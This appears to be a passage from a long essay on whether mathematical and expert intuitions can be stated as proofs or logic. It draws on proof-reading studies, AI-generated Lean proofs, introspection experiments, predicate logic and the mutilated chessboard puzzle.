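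Thurston thought that mathematicians are not very good at checking that a proof is formally correct, but are good at detecting its weak points. He thought their theorems are reliable mainly because mathematicians think carefully and critically about ideas. He did not want to lower the standard of proof. When he said that he had proved his geometrization theorem for a class of three-dimensional spaces, he meant that he had a clear and complete flow of ideas, including details, that had withstood scrutiny. But how easily he could convey those ideas depended on his audience. He could explain some parts to topologists in two minutes but needed an hour to explain them to analysts, and for other parts it was the other way round.

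Thurston therefore partly supports the idea that a written proof differs from the thinking behind it. But the thinking he describes already contained a proof in a form that suited him, rather than just a feeling followed by an unrelated argument.

Thurston's essay was also a defence of his own work, and *Mathematical Illustration* (2026) points out that readers often forget this context. He was replying to Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn, who had cited geometrization as a case of insight whose proof was never fully published. In *Response to comments on “Theoretical mathematics”*, Jaffe and Quinn warned that a mathematician of his extraordinary power should be careful about generalising from his own experience.

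In *How Mathematicians Determine if an Argument Is a Valid Proof*, Weber (2008) observed eight mathematicians reading purported proofs and then interviewed them. They sometimes constructed a rigorous argument for a doubtful step, but they also reasoned informally or tried examples. A step that held for every number they tried could convince them without a proof. How they checked also depended on whether a student or a mathematician had written the proof.

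In *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs*, Inglis and Alcock (2012) recorded the eye movements of 12 mathematicians and 18 undergraduates. The students spent a larger share of their time looking at formulas. The mathematicians looked back and forth between consecutive lines more often, which suggests that they were working out why one line followed from another. This is some evidence that mathematicians use the steps of a proof, though eye movements can't show which steps convinced them.

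Mathematicians do not always agree on whether a proof is valid. In *On Mathematicians' Different Standards When Evaluating Elementary Proofs*, Inglis, Mejía-Ramos, Weber and colleagues (2013) asked 109 research mathematicians to judge a short argument from undergraduate calculus, and found substantial disagreement about its validity. Those who had called it valid usually kept that judgement after seeing a reason other mathematicians had given for rejecting it. This slightly weakens Azzouni's argument from agreement, although a study of one unusual argument cannot show how often mathematicians disagree about ordinary proofs.

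Mejía-Ramos and Weber (2014) surveyed 118 mathematicians about how they read published proofs. Many said they read proofs for ideas they could use in their own work, and that they were often confident in a proof because it came from a source they trusted. The survey relied on mathematicians' descriptions of their general habits and did not observe them reading particular proofs. If these descriptions are accurate, a mathematician who has access to a published proof may still believe the theorem mainly because someone else checked it.

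### Proofs that nobody yet understands

Until recently, a mathematician who trusted someone else's proof could assume that at least its author understood it. Computers began to change this in 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough for any map. According to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), they used a human strategy to reduce the problem to a finite number of cases, which a computer then checked. Their work started a long debate about whether an argument no human can survey is a proof. Thurston thought that few people doubted the theorem, and that the controversy reflected a desire to understand why it is true.

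In July 2025, programs from Google DeepMind and OpenAI wrote informal proofs that earned gold-medal scores on International Mathematical Olympiad problems, which are set for school students. By May 2026, the company Axiom was publishing readable proofs paired with Lean versions, according to Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026).

OpenAI released solutions to ten research problems in August. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) noted that the release included a paper, Lean proofs, and a document in which the model "reconstructs how the proof came together" from reasoning that OpenAI did not publish. Readers therefore had informal and formal proofs, but only a reconstruction of how the model found them.

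On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. It had given the model about 4,000 problems. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have a Lean version. On 7 October, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports OpenAI's statement that it found the problems with the manuscripts in an internal audit, but Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), citing *Scientific American*, credits outside experts with finding the error.

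Later reports on the review are mixed. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but worries about the proofs that have no Lean version. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty manuscripts in his field, number theory. He thought seven were relevant, and only one of these had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Melissa Lee of Monash University reported that a senior colleague could not make sense of the manuscript on one of his favourite problems. If such a manuscript has a sound Lean proof, the colleague could come to know that the theorem is true without understanding why.

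Lean can establish only the statement it is given, which may not be the one people have in mind. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes a project in which Lean accepted 34 of 71 tasks because of a shortcut in a definition, not a real proof. In another case, a human reviewer noticed that a result about gases held only trivially, because a class of objects it referred to contained only the zero function.

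Reading a theorem's statement takes far less work than reading its proof. *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (2026) measured the Lean files from OpenAI's August release and found 379 times as much proof as material a person must read to confirm what it proves. But the reader must be a specialist who also knows Lean, and OpenAI's records indicate that no human expert had checked that material.

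A Lean proof may also differ from the written proof it accompanies. In September, OpenAI announced a proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids, can break down in finite time. Bastounis and colleagues compared OpenAI's paper with the accompanying Lean code. One lemma in the paper bounds a function's derivatives up to order m using those of another function up to order m + 4. The closest Lean theorem uses a different infinite sum and so needs derivatives up to order m + 5, which makes it weaker. Elsewhere, the code proves a different bound from the paper's, by a substantially different argument.

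Bastounis and colleagues argue that the Lean code supports the theorem but offers no assurance about the argument in the paper. They do not claim that the written proof is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, OpenAI responded that its models may have come up with two distinct proofs. A mathematician who is convinced by the Lean result but cites the paper as her reason would misstate the basis of her belief, even if every line of the paper is correct.

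Some mathematicians resist calling a checked derivation a proof. *Banach lattices and phase retrieval* (2026) describes a technical construction that the researchers doubted and decided to run through Lean. Citing Thurston, they write that they "did not feel that we had a proof of this theorem". For another result, though, they say Lean gave them complete confidence in their argument.

OpenAI's next big announcement, on 26 October, separated checking from understanding even more sharply. The company said that its model had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, a mathematical framework used in particle physics, but a committee of five physicists withheld the 1,147-page document explaining the proof. The committee later released the Lean code, a validation and an assessment, but kept the document secret. In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, Peter Woit of Columbia University argues that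 the code proves a weak kind of existence that the official statement of the problem excludes. He also reports that within hours other groups were using AI agents to write explanations from the code. These explanations may help people understand why the derivation works, but they are reconstructions from the finished code, not from a record of how OpenAI's model found the derivation.

### When the proof is the basis

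The student who sketched the curve is in the same position as the chess player. Her proof is a reconstruction, because she was convinced before she had it, but it can later become the basis of her belief. She doesn't need the Lean text for this, and it doesn't change her basis unless she starts to rely on it.

Someone who believes a theorem only because Lean accepted a derivation bases her belief on the checker's reliability, not on the considerations in the derivation. Learning of a bug in Lean's kernel would shake her belief. Learning that the derivation used a different lemma than she had supposed probably would not, provided that Lean still accepted it. A mathematician who believes a theorem because he trusts the journal that published it is in a similar position. Both may know that the theorem is true, but if they repeat the proof as their reason for believing it, they are giving grounds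 that they have not used.

A belief can be based on part of a long proof. Andrew Wiles announced a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in June 1993. That October, Thurston wrote that experts had quickly come to believe it was basically correct, on the basis of high-level ideas and long before anyone could check the details. By then, reviewers had found a serious gap, which Wiles and Richard Taylor closed a year later by replacing part of the argument. Experts convinced in the summer of 1993 could not have based their belief on the replacement, which did not exist yet. But the published proof kept Wiles's overall strategy, so it includes much of what had convinced them.

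## How accurately do people report why they judged as they did?

Nobody can now check what made Poincaré certain on the omnibus, but psychologists can check simpler cases. An experimenter can change one feature of a situation for half of the participants. If the two halves then judge differently, that feature affected their judgements, whatever the participants say about it. Psychologists can test the self-report claim by comparing the participants' explanations with the effect the experiment found.

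### Stockings, cords and a job applicant

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, reviewed many such tests and added several of their own. In the best known, they laid out four pairs of nylon stockings in a store and asked 52 passers-by which pair was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when asked to explain their choice, and virtually everyone denied that it had influenced them when the interviewer suggested it.

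Nisbett and Wilson suspect that people looked along the row from left to right and held off choosing until they had seen everything. A shopper who did this may have thought the last pair felt finest and picked it for that reason. She would then be right about the basis of her choice and unaware only of part of what made the pair feel finer. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) similarly argues that people who cite the experiment as evidence against introspection are mistaken about what introspection is supposed to reveal. Nisbett and Wilson concede that some other feature may have mattered more than the one they varied, and that shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly.

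Another of their experiments is closer to the case of an expert who blurts out an answer. They had 81 students memorise pairs of words, such as "ocean" and "moon", and then asked them to name things, such as a detergent. Learning the pairs doubled the frequency of related answers, such as "Tide", from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could still recall nearly all the pairs, but they almost never gave one as the reason for an answer. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mothers used it. Some of them were probably right, since half of the related answers would have come up without the pairs. When the experimenters asked directly about the pairs, about a third of the students said the words had probably affected their answers. But these reports matched the real influence poorly. For some answers nobody reported any influence, and for others many more students reported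 it than the pairs had probably influenced.

In Norman Maier's two-string problem, from 1931, people had to tie together two cords that hung from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other. The hardest solution was to tie a weight to one cord and set it swinging. When people had been stuck for several minutes, Maier walked past and casually set a cord moving, and they typically found the solution within 45 seconds. He immediately asked how the idea had come to them. A common answer was "It just dawned on me", and a psychology professor described imagining monkeys swinging from trees. Even under persistent questioning, slightly fewer than a third mentioned the moving cord.

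That third may not have remembered the moving cord's effect either. Maier first showed some people another hint, a weight twirling on a cord, which he had found useless. All of them said the twirling had helped and the moving cord had not.

Nisbett and Wilson think people mostly explain their own judgements by working out a plausible cause, much as an onlooker would. Someone who says he enjoyed a party because he liked the guests may only have asked why people enjoy parties and then checked that his worst enemies weren't there.

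Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this idea by giving women a long file on an applicant for a job as a counsellor. They varied five facts, including whether the applicant was attractive, had excellent academic credentials, or had spilled coffee during her interview. The women judged how intelligent, likeable, sympathetic and flexible she was, and said how much each fact had influenced them. For intelligence, their reports had a correlation of 0.94 with the facts' real effects, where 1 would be a perfect match. For the other three judgements, the correlations ranged from −0.31 to 0.14. Other people, who were given only a description of the facts, predicted the effects about as well for all four judgements, with a correlation of 0.98 for intelligence.

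So an accurate report doesn't prove that someone has looked into her own mind, because she may just have a good theory about people. But these correlations compare group averages for only five facts, and some individuals may have known what had swayed them even if the averages don't reflect it. Critics who reanalysed the data concluded that the women did have some access to their own reasons. Nisbett and Wilson say they chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, so their results can't show how often people are wrong in general.

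### Defending a choice one did not make

The stockings experiment shows that position influenced the group, but not which shoppers it influenced. *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005) describes a way to catch individuals giving a false reason. The researchers showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. For three of the fifteen pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the photograph the participant had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it.

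Participants noticed only 13% of the 354 swaps at the time. The figure rises to no more than 26% if it includes everyone who said afterwards that they had noticed. Their explanations for swapped faces were about as long, detailed, emotional and confident as those for their real choices. Some explanations mentioned a feature that only the wrong face had, such as dark hair when the participant had chosen a blonde woman. Others fit only the original choice, such as when a participant mentioned a smile while looking at a solemn face.

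Petter Johansson told the British Psychological Society's research digest that interviews after the experiment ruled out the possibility that people had noticed the swap but felt too awkward to say so. The team later got similar results with jams and teas, where tasters detected no more than a third of the swaps.

Johansson, Hall and colleagues present this method as a continuation of Nisbett and Wilson's work in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* (2006), and they say no research programme had taken that work up. But the two kinds of experiment test different things. The card trick happens after the choice, so it can't show that someone didn't know why she made it. She may have known that she liked the smile, and then lost track of which face she had picked. A preference between two strangers' faces is also easier to lose track of than an answer someone has argued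 for. The experiment does show that a listener can't rely on confidence or detail to tell a true reason from an invented one.

### No access, or a false account?

In an earlier experiment by Nisbett and Stanley Schachter, some people took a dummy pill that they believed would cause palpitations and trembling, and then accepted a series of increasingly strong electric shocks. They tolerated four times as much current as people who could attribute those symptoms only to the shocks. When the experimenter asked pill-takers why they had taken so much, a typical answer began, "Gee, I don't really know," followed by a guess that the person had got used to shocks while building radios as a teenager.

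This answer contains two different failures. The man has *no access* to the process, so he can't find out what caused his behaviour by reflecting on it, and he admits this in his first sentence. He risks giving a *false account* only when he goes on to talk about the radios. Psychologists call a false account confabulation when the speaker believes it.

People can lack access to a mental process without giving a false account of it, or give a false account despite having access. When asked for their mother's maiden name and then how they remembered it, most people say that it just came to them. They have no access to the process, but they haven't said anything false about it. The participant holding the wrong photograph gives a false account, although she may have had access to her reasons for the original choice. The women who correctly reported what had influenced their judgements of intelligence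 may have done so without any access to the process.

The claim about self-report concerns whether people have access to what caused their judgements. Joe in Australia says he was sure of an answer but couldn't convey why, which isn't confabulation. A mathematician who publishes a proof she found after she was already convinced isn't giving a false account either, because a proof doesn't describe how its author came to believe the theorem. Her account would be false only if she presented the proof as what first convinced her. Experiments in which people confabulate therefore don't show that explaining a judgement afterwards is dishonest, but they do show how easily someone could slip from explaining a judgement to misreporting what caused it.

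### Choosing a home to rent

*Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) provides the best recent evidence against the self-report claim. Participants made 100 choices, each between two rental homes described in a table of nine attributes, such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. In another version, they chose between films and had to watch the trailer of one they had picked. Afterwards, they reported how much weight they had given each attribute and whether they had used any of three shortcuts, such as basing the decision on a single attribute.

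The researchers fitted mathematical models to each person's choices to estimate the weights they had actually used. The correlation between reported and estimated weights averaged 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 in the study of films, with roughly 240 people in each. About half of the people choosing homes had used only one attribute, which is easy to report. Without those people, the averages were still 0.75 and 0.82.

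People described their overall method less accurately. Between 35% and 47% identified the right combination of shortcuts, though only about 17% would have done so by guessing.

Morris and colleagues also addressed Nisbett and Bellows's concern that an outsider might do just as well. They showed observers all of a participant's choices and paid them according to how accurately they worked out the weights. The observers did fairly well, but the participants did better, even though they weren't paid for accuracy. The participants' reports explained twice as much of the variation in the weights for homes as the observers' reports did, and five times as much for films.

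People with more experience of choosing homes or films reported their weights no more accurately than those with less. This counts against the possibility that people work out their weights from things they know about themselves but observers don't, such as that they have always hated small kitchens.

Many psychologists would not have expected these results. Morris and colleagues described the experiment on homes to 147 decision scientists, who on average predicted a correlation of 0.44. Only three predicted 0.80, and none went higher. Earlier studies may have found low accuracy partly because researchers assumed that everyone weighs all the attributes in proportion to their importance. The models suggest that only 40% of participants did so.

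However, the experiment made introspection fairly easy. Participants saw the attributes listed by name, had to wait seven seconds before each choice, and knew from the start to pay attention to how they chose. An expert who sees an answer at once has no such list, and may not know which features of the problem she is responding to. Individual accuracy also ranged from near perfect to worse than chance, and people who rated themselves as insightful were not reliably more accurate.

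### Thinking aloud

All of these reports came after the judgement. In 1980, Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon proposed asking people to say their thoughts as they have them. On their theory, people can voice whatever they are currently attending to. Describing an image takes longer than saying a thought that is already in words, but it shouldn't change what they think next. Explaining a thought, however, can change how they do the task, because they have to look for reasons they might not otherwise have considered.

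In 2011, Mark Fox, Ericsson and Ryan Best combined 94 comparisons of people who spoke during a task with people who worked silently, covering nearly 3,500 participants. Thinking aloud had no detectable effect on performance (the correlation was −0.03), but asking people to describe or explain what they were doing improved it. Speaking of any kind tended to slow people down.

This supports the theory, although Ericsson was testing his own idea. It doesn't show that what people say is complete, because a person could think aloud without any effect on her performance and still leave out something that influenced her. According to the theory, recognising something brings only the result to a person's attention, so she can't report the steps that led to it. Ericsson and Simon therefore agree with Nisbett and Wilson about some intuitions. If the chess player simply recognised that the covering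 was impossible, thinking aloud would produce only the word "impossible".

Where people do have intermediate thoughts, thinking aloud can reveal differences that their answers don't show. *Tell Us What You Really Think* (2023) had 201 people think aloud while answering trick questions. In one, Mary's father has five daughters, four of whom are named Nana, Nene, Nini and Nono. Many people want to call the fifth Nunu, but she must be Mary. Most people who answered such questions correctly had stopped to reflect, but some had not, although psychologists usually assume that everyone who answers correctly has done so.

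Craig Kaplan and Simon applied the method to the chessboard puzzle in 1990. Their participants usually started by trying to place dominoes. One graduate student spent 18 hours on the puzzle and filled 61 pages of a notebook without solving it. People tended to make progress when they looked for what their failed attempts had in common and noticed that the two squares left over always had the same colour. They solved the puzzle faster when the board drew attention to the pairing of squares, for example with "bread" and "butter" written on alternate squares, than when the squares were blank.

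These people noticed the crucial feature before they had the colouring proof, and said so at the time, so the proof was not an invention after the fact. But they were novices working slowly, and we can't infer from their protocols whether someone who answers within seconds has noticed the same thing.

### A shortcut that children used before they could describe it

Solution times can sometimes show what a person doesn't report. In *From Unconscious to Conscious Insights*, Siegler (2006) describes an experiment that he and Elsbeth Stern published in 1998. They gave German second-graders problems such as 18 + 24 − 24 once a week for eight weeks. A child can add and then subtract, or notice that the last two numbers cancel out and answer "18". Eight of the 39 children already used this shortcut in the first session, so Siegler and Stern followed the other 31.

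After each problem, they asked the child how he or she had solved it. If a child answered within four seconds and showed no sign of calculating, they counted this as use of the shortcut. They classed the use as conscious if the child said that no calculation had been necessary, and as unconscious if the child claimed to have added and subtracted.

Almost 90% of the children used the shortcut unconsciously before they used it consciously. Their average solution time fell abruptly from 12 seconds on the three problems before their first unconscious use to less than three seconds. According to Siegler and Stern, when every problem allowed the shortcut, 80% of the children reported it within five problems of when their solution times first showed they were using it.

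This is good evidence that people can have an insight before they can report it. The children's account was also false, since they answered too quickly to have done the arithmetic they described. Most of them described the shortcut a few problems later, so they can't have lacked the words. Some may have thought skipping the sums was cheating, but this wouldn't easily explain why they admitted to it so soon afterwards.

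The later report also described something the children had already been doing. Likewise, an expert who can explain a judgement only afterwards may be describing accurately how she made it, and the delay alone does not make her explanation a reconstruction.

Siegler and Roberto Araya later built a computer simulation to explain the delay. In the simulation, a child can describe a strategy only once the number of times she has used it, multiplied by how long it usually takes, passes a threshold. The shortcut is so quick that she has to use it several times before she can describe it. This would suggest that experts can describe even very fast methods if they use them often enough. Ericsson and Simon's theory suggests the opposite for skills that become automatic with practice, because people no longer pay attention to the steps. Siegler and Araya designed their simulation to reproduce the children's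 results, so those results don't show which view is right about experts.

### Does putting a judgement into words spoil it?

Some experts refuse to explain their intuitions because they think explaining an intuition would damage it. There is some evidence for this. In 1990, Jonathan Schooler and Tonya Engstler-Schooler showed people a video of a bank robbery and had some of them write a description of the robber's face. Of these people, 38% then picked him out of a set of photographs, compared with 64% of those who had done something else. Schooler called the effect *verbal overshadowing*.

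In 2014, more than thirty laboratories repeated the experiment. The effect was about 4 percentage points when people wrote the description soon after the video, but about 16 points when 22 laboratories had them wait twenty minutes before writing it, as in the original. So verbal overshadowing is real, but smaller than it first appeared, and it depends on timing.

Ericsson (2002) points out that the researchers in these experiments told people what to put into words, whereas people who think aloud can say whatever comes to mind. This fits the 2011 finding that thinking aloud does no harm on average. The evidence on insight puzzles is less clear. Schooler, Stellan Ohlsson and Kevin Brooks reported in 1993 that speaking while working made people worse at such puzzles but not at ordinary reasoning problems. In 2004, Jessica Fleck and Robert Weisberg found no such harm with a puzzle about fixing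 a candle to a wall.

Giving reasons can also change a preference. In 1991, Timothy Wilson and Jonathan Schooler asked 49 students to taste and rate five strawberry jams. The ratings of students who weren't asked for reasons correlated 0.55 on average with the rankings of expert tasters. For students who wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam before rating them, the correlation was 0.11. The students who gave reasons may have settled on ones that were easy to put into words and then rated the jams to match.

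None of this can impair a judgement that someone has already made. If the chess player says "impossible" and then writes out a proof, writing the proof can't have affected her answer, but it may affect how she approaches the next puzzle or what she remembers about this one.

### When to believe a report

People report most accurately on thoughts they were paying attention to, especially if they report them at the time or immediately afterwards. When they describe their thoughts only after finishing a task, they forget a good deal and sometimes make things up. It is also safer to ask someone what is going through her mind than to ask her to justify herself, because she can justify herself with reasons that only occurred to her when she was asked.

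Nisbett and Wilson expect people to identify the cause of a judgement correctly when it is easy to notice and plausible, and there are few other plausible candidates. Someone who dislikes a stranger for hitting him will know why. People should be much less accurate when the cause is the order in which they saw things, a contrast with the previous item, another person's posture, or the absence of something they would normally expect. An expert could easily respond to any of these without knowing it.

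When clinical psychologists and stockbrokers said how much weight they gave to various indicators, their answers partly matched their actual judgements, though with serious discrepancies. Nisbett and Wilson suspect that the experts were repeating what they had learned about how such judgements should be made. To test this, they suggest asking experts for their weights before they see any cases, or asking them to guess a colleague's. If these answers predict an expert's judgements as well as the report she gives after judging, that report reflects her training and is no evidence that she has access to her own thinking.

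The chess player's training has taught her about the colours of squares, so "the missing corners match" would seem plausible to her whether or not it was her actual reason. If she mentioned the corners aloud before she said "impossible", she probably relied on them. If she mentioned them only after writing out the proof, we should be less sure. We could then give her a board with both top corners missing. Those corners have opposite colours, and 31 dominoes can cover the rest, with three placed horizontally in the top row and four in each of the other rows. If she says "impossible" just as quickly, the colours of the corners probably weren't what convinced her the first time.

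## Can predicate logic state what an expert responds to?

If the chess player said "impossible" because the missing corners have the same colour, one line of predicate logic can state what she responded to. The expressibility claim is more plausible when an expert takes in many features at once. For example, a judge at a dog show might look at each dog for a few seconds and say yes or no. She responds to 21 *cues*, such as clear eyes or a level back, and says yes whenever at least 11 of them are present. She isn't aware of doing this, and as far as she can tell, some dogs just look right.

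### Listing every case

A simple example is a judge who uses only three cues, A, B and C, and says yes when at least two are present. A *truth table* gives the judge's answer to every combination of cues. The last row of the table below groups the four combinations that get a "no".

| Cues present | Answer | Entry in the list |
|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | Yes | A ∧ B ∧ C |
| A and B only | Yes | A ∧ B ∧ ¬C |
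| A and C only | Yes | A ∧ ¬B ∧ C |
| B and C only | Yes | ¬A ∧ B ∧ C |
| One or none | No | None |

The sign ¬ stands for "not" and ∨ for "or". Joining the four entries with ∨ gives a formula that is true exactly when the judge says yes. The same method works for any yes-or-no judgement over finitely many cues, provided the judge always gives the same answer to the same combination. The formula doesn't need the quantifiers "all" or "some". So if the expressibility claim means that no formula could match such a judge's answers, it is false.

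The formula may be extremely long, though. Some details in the list are redundant. If A and B are present, the answer is yes with or without C, so (A ∧ B) ∨ (A ∧ C) ∨ (B ∧ C) is enough. With 21 cues, the truth table has 2,097,152 rows, and the dog-show judge says yes in half of them. Removing the redundant details still leaves 352,716 entries, one for each way of choosing 11 cues out of 21. Removing any of these entries would make the formula reject a dog with exactly those 11 cues.

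### One sentence instead of 352,716 entries

Predicate logic allows a much shorter statement, because a variable can stand for any of the cues. Let Present(x) mean that the dog has cue x, and let x ≠ y mean that x and y are different cues. For the judge with three cues, the whole list becomes:

∃x∃y(x ≠ y ∧ Present(x) ∧ Present(y))

For the dog-show judge, the sentence has 11 variables. It contains 11 statements that a cue is present and 55 statements that two cues are different, one for each pair of variables. Without those 55 statements, a single cue could be assigned to all 11 variables. The sentence fills a few lines and is true of exactly the same dogs as the list.

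This shortcut works only because every cue counts equally. If clear eyes count three times as much as a level back, the answer depends on which cues are present, not just on whether there are 11 of them. A list of cases would still work, but a short statement needs arithmetic. We can give each cue a weight w, and let p be 1 if the cue is present and 0 if it is absent. The judge says yes when w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + w₂₁p₂₁ reaches some threshold. Predicate logic can include this formula if we add symbols for numbers, addition and multiplication, along with axioms for how they behave.

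Many possible judgements cannot be stated briefly in any language, because there are 2 to the power of 2,097,152 ways to assign yes or no to the rows of the truth table, far more than the number of short sentences. But a person probably could not learn to judge dogs in a way that followed no pattern, since seeing one dog would not help them judge the next.

### Explaining a single answer

Researchers in formal explainable AI use logic to prove facts about a program's outputs, often to explain a single output. An *abductive explanation* is a set of facts about a case that guarantees the output whatever the other facts are, and that would no longer guarantee it if any fact were removed from the set. *Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification* (2026) notes that a case can have several such explanations, and describes how to find one by removing facts one at a time.

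If a dog has 13 of the 21 cues, we start with all 21 facts about it and go down the list, deleting each fact that the guarantee doesn't need. This removes all eight facts about absent cues and the first two about present cues. The other 11 have to stay. Going through the list in a different order could leave a different 11, and there are 78 possible sets of 11.

Each of the 78 explanations is correct, since the judge would say yes to any dog with the 11 cues it lists. But a breeder who reads only one of them can't tell that any other 11 of the 13 cues would also be enough, and he may wrongly conclude that the two missing cues don't matter. If he saw all 78, he might notice that each cue appears in exactly 66 of them and guess that the cues count equally, but a method that returns one explanation doesn't show him this pattern.

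These explanations take a lot of computation for neural networks, because each deletion requires a proof that no permitted change to the deleted features could alter the output. Features that are each unnecessary alone also can't always be deleted together. Any one of the dog's 13 cues can be deleted, but not three at once. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) gets around this by calculating the most that a batch of pixels could change a network's output, and deleting the batch if even that change would be harmless.

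Boumazouza and colleagues tested the method on four networks that recognise handwritten digits or traffic signs. With a final step to make them minimal, the explanations averaged 114 to 333 pixels and took 9 to 138 seconds each. They were smaller than those from the leading earlier method on three of the four networks. Boumazouza and colleagues also report the first explanations of this type for a deeper network that classifies small colour photographs, for which exact methods are impractical. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) reduces computation differently, by starting with a much smaller version of the network and refining it as needed.

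The guarantee in the image experiments is weaker than in the dog-show example because it covers only slight changes to the other pixels. A list of 300 pixels may also be enough to guarantee the answer "stop sign", but few people would recognise it as a reason.

### The chessboard without its colours

We could state the dog-show judge's list as a sentence once we could refer to cues in general, and the chessboard puzzle shows even more clearly how much depends on vocabulary. McCarthy (1964) wrote the puzzle as 15 sentences about the numbers 1 to 8. Four predicates describe which neighbouring square a square shares its domino with, and a fifth marks a square as uncovered. The sentences require every square to satisfy exactly one of these predicates and only the two missing corners to be uncovered. They also require the predicates for neighbouring squares to be consistent about any domino the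 squares share, and no domino to extend past the edge. A covering would make all 15 sentences true, so proving that none exists means deriving a contradiction from them.

The sentences state the problem completely but do not mention colours. McCarthy later wrote that their language cannot express the colours of the squares or the number of squares with a given property. Someone could still define "black" in this language by naming each of the 32 black squares, but this would be another list like the dog-show judge's. It wouldn't show what the black squares have in common or help with a larger board.

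In the mid-1990s, McCarthy rewrote the argument in set theory, using axioms in predicate logic. This let him define a square's colour as the remainder after dividing the sum of its row and column numbers by 2, and the usual colouring proof then works. McCarthy considers defining colour a creative step, but not a solution by itself. For him, the key step is that the dominoes cover equal numbers of each colour.

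Both versions use predicate logic, but only the second contains the idea that makes the puzzle easy. Someone who read only the 1964 sentences might therefore conclude that logic can't capture what the chess player saw.

### Why the short proof is hard for a machine to find

Many automated provers use *resolution*, a method that works with *clauses*. A clause is a list of statements, at least one of which must be true. Resolution derives "B or C" from "A or B" and "not A or C", because A is either true or false. The prover repeats this step until it derives an empty clause, which is a contradiction.

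Dantchev and Riis (2001), in *“Planar” tautologies, hard for Resolution*, proved that the length of any resolution proof for the chessboard puzzle grows exponentially with the width of the board. They treat a proof as a game in which one player pretends to have a covering. The other asks where individual dominoes lie, hoping to catch a contradiction, and may forget earlier answers. At some point the questioner has to remember more answers the wider the board is, and she needs a next move ready for exponentially many combinations of them. The colour argument needs only two totals, however large the board is.

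The difficulty also shows up in practice. Heule, Kiesl and Biere (2019), in *Clausal Proofs of Mutilated Chessboards*, report that no program in a 2018 competition could solve the puzzle on a 19 by 19 or 20 by 20 board within 5,000 seconds. With two corners missing, the 19 by 19 board has 359 squares. A person could rule out a covering without thinking about colours, because dominoes can't cover an odd number of squares.

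A short proof needs rules of inference that can use the colours, as well as a way to express them. On the standard board, we could require at least one domino on each of the 32 squares of one colour, and allow at most one on each of the 30 squares of the other. Since every domino covers one square of each colour, there must be at least 32 dominoes and at most 30. Heule and colleagues point out that clauses like these are still hard for resolution, but easy for cutting planes, a method that can add inequalities together. (Their description swaps the two colours, which would remove the contradiction.)

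More recent work supports this. *Apply All, Prove Once* (2026) obtains compact proofs by adding formulas that calculate remainders after division by 3. This is enough because the numbers of black and white squares differ by 2, which is not a multiple of 3. *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization* (2026) compares specialised programs on five test versions of the puzzle. A program whose proof format allows reasoning with inequalities solved all five, while the baseline solved two and a program using another format solved one. The programs differed in other ways too, so the format may not account for the whole gap.

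Heule and colleagues also found a short argument that uses neither colours nor counting. Two horizontal dominoes, one directly above the other, cover the same four squares as two vertical dominoes side by side, so if a covering exists, one exists without any such horizontal pair. Ruling out this pattern and one other leaves so few arrangements that an ordinary prover can deal with a 50-by-50 board. They noticed the argument while studying proofs their program had generated, and they think computers should find short arguments of their own instead of imitating human thinking. Such a proof gives good grounds for the answer "impossible", but it would probably be a poor guess at the chess player's basis for that answer.

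People have also written out the colour proof in full for proof assistants. Paulson's *A Simple Formalization and Proof for the Mutilated Chess Board* does this in fewer than 120 lines, while earlier versions took from 300 to more than 500. It is short largely because it defines a tiling as either the empty set or a smaller tiling plus one tile that doesn't overlap it. Paulson still had to prove things that informal versions leave out, such as that the board has finitely many squares. This matters because dominoes can cover an infinite board even with a black square removed. The chess player probably didn't consider infinite boards, so even a formal proof built around her own idea likely includes steps that played no part in her judgement.

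### Are rules the wrong shape for expertise?

The difficulties so far have been about length and vocabulary. Cheng (2026), in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, argues for a deeper obstacle. Cheng discusses *tacit knowledge*, which people use but cannot fully put into words. The sociologist Harry Collins argued that the physics of riding a bicycle is explicable in principle, but that people can't calculate fast enough to ride by it. Cheng thinks Collins treats a problem of structure as one of quantity.

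The main example is Cook Ding, who carves oxen with great skill in the ancient Chinese text *Zhuangzi*. The best angle for his wrist depends on the width of the gap between the bones, which depends on how deep the blade has gone. That depends on how hard he pushed, which depends on the earlier angle of his wrist. All of these vary continuously and affect one another. Cheng concludes that no number of if-then rules can capture such a skill.

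Cheng also offers a proof that no set of human-readable rules can fully explain a large language model. Such rules would be equivalent to an expert system, a program that applies if-then rules taken from specialists, but experience shows that expert systems are weaker than language models.

This proof doesn't work, because experience shows at most that the expert systems people have built are weaker than language models. An expert system whose rules matched a language model on every input would be exactly as capable as the model.

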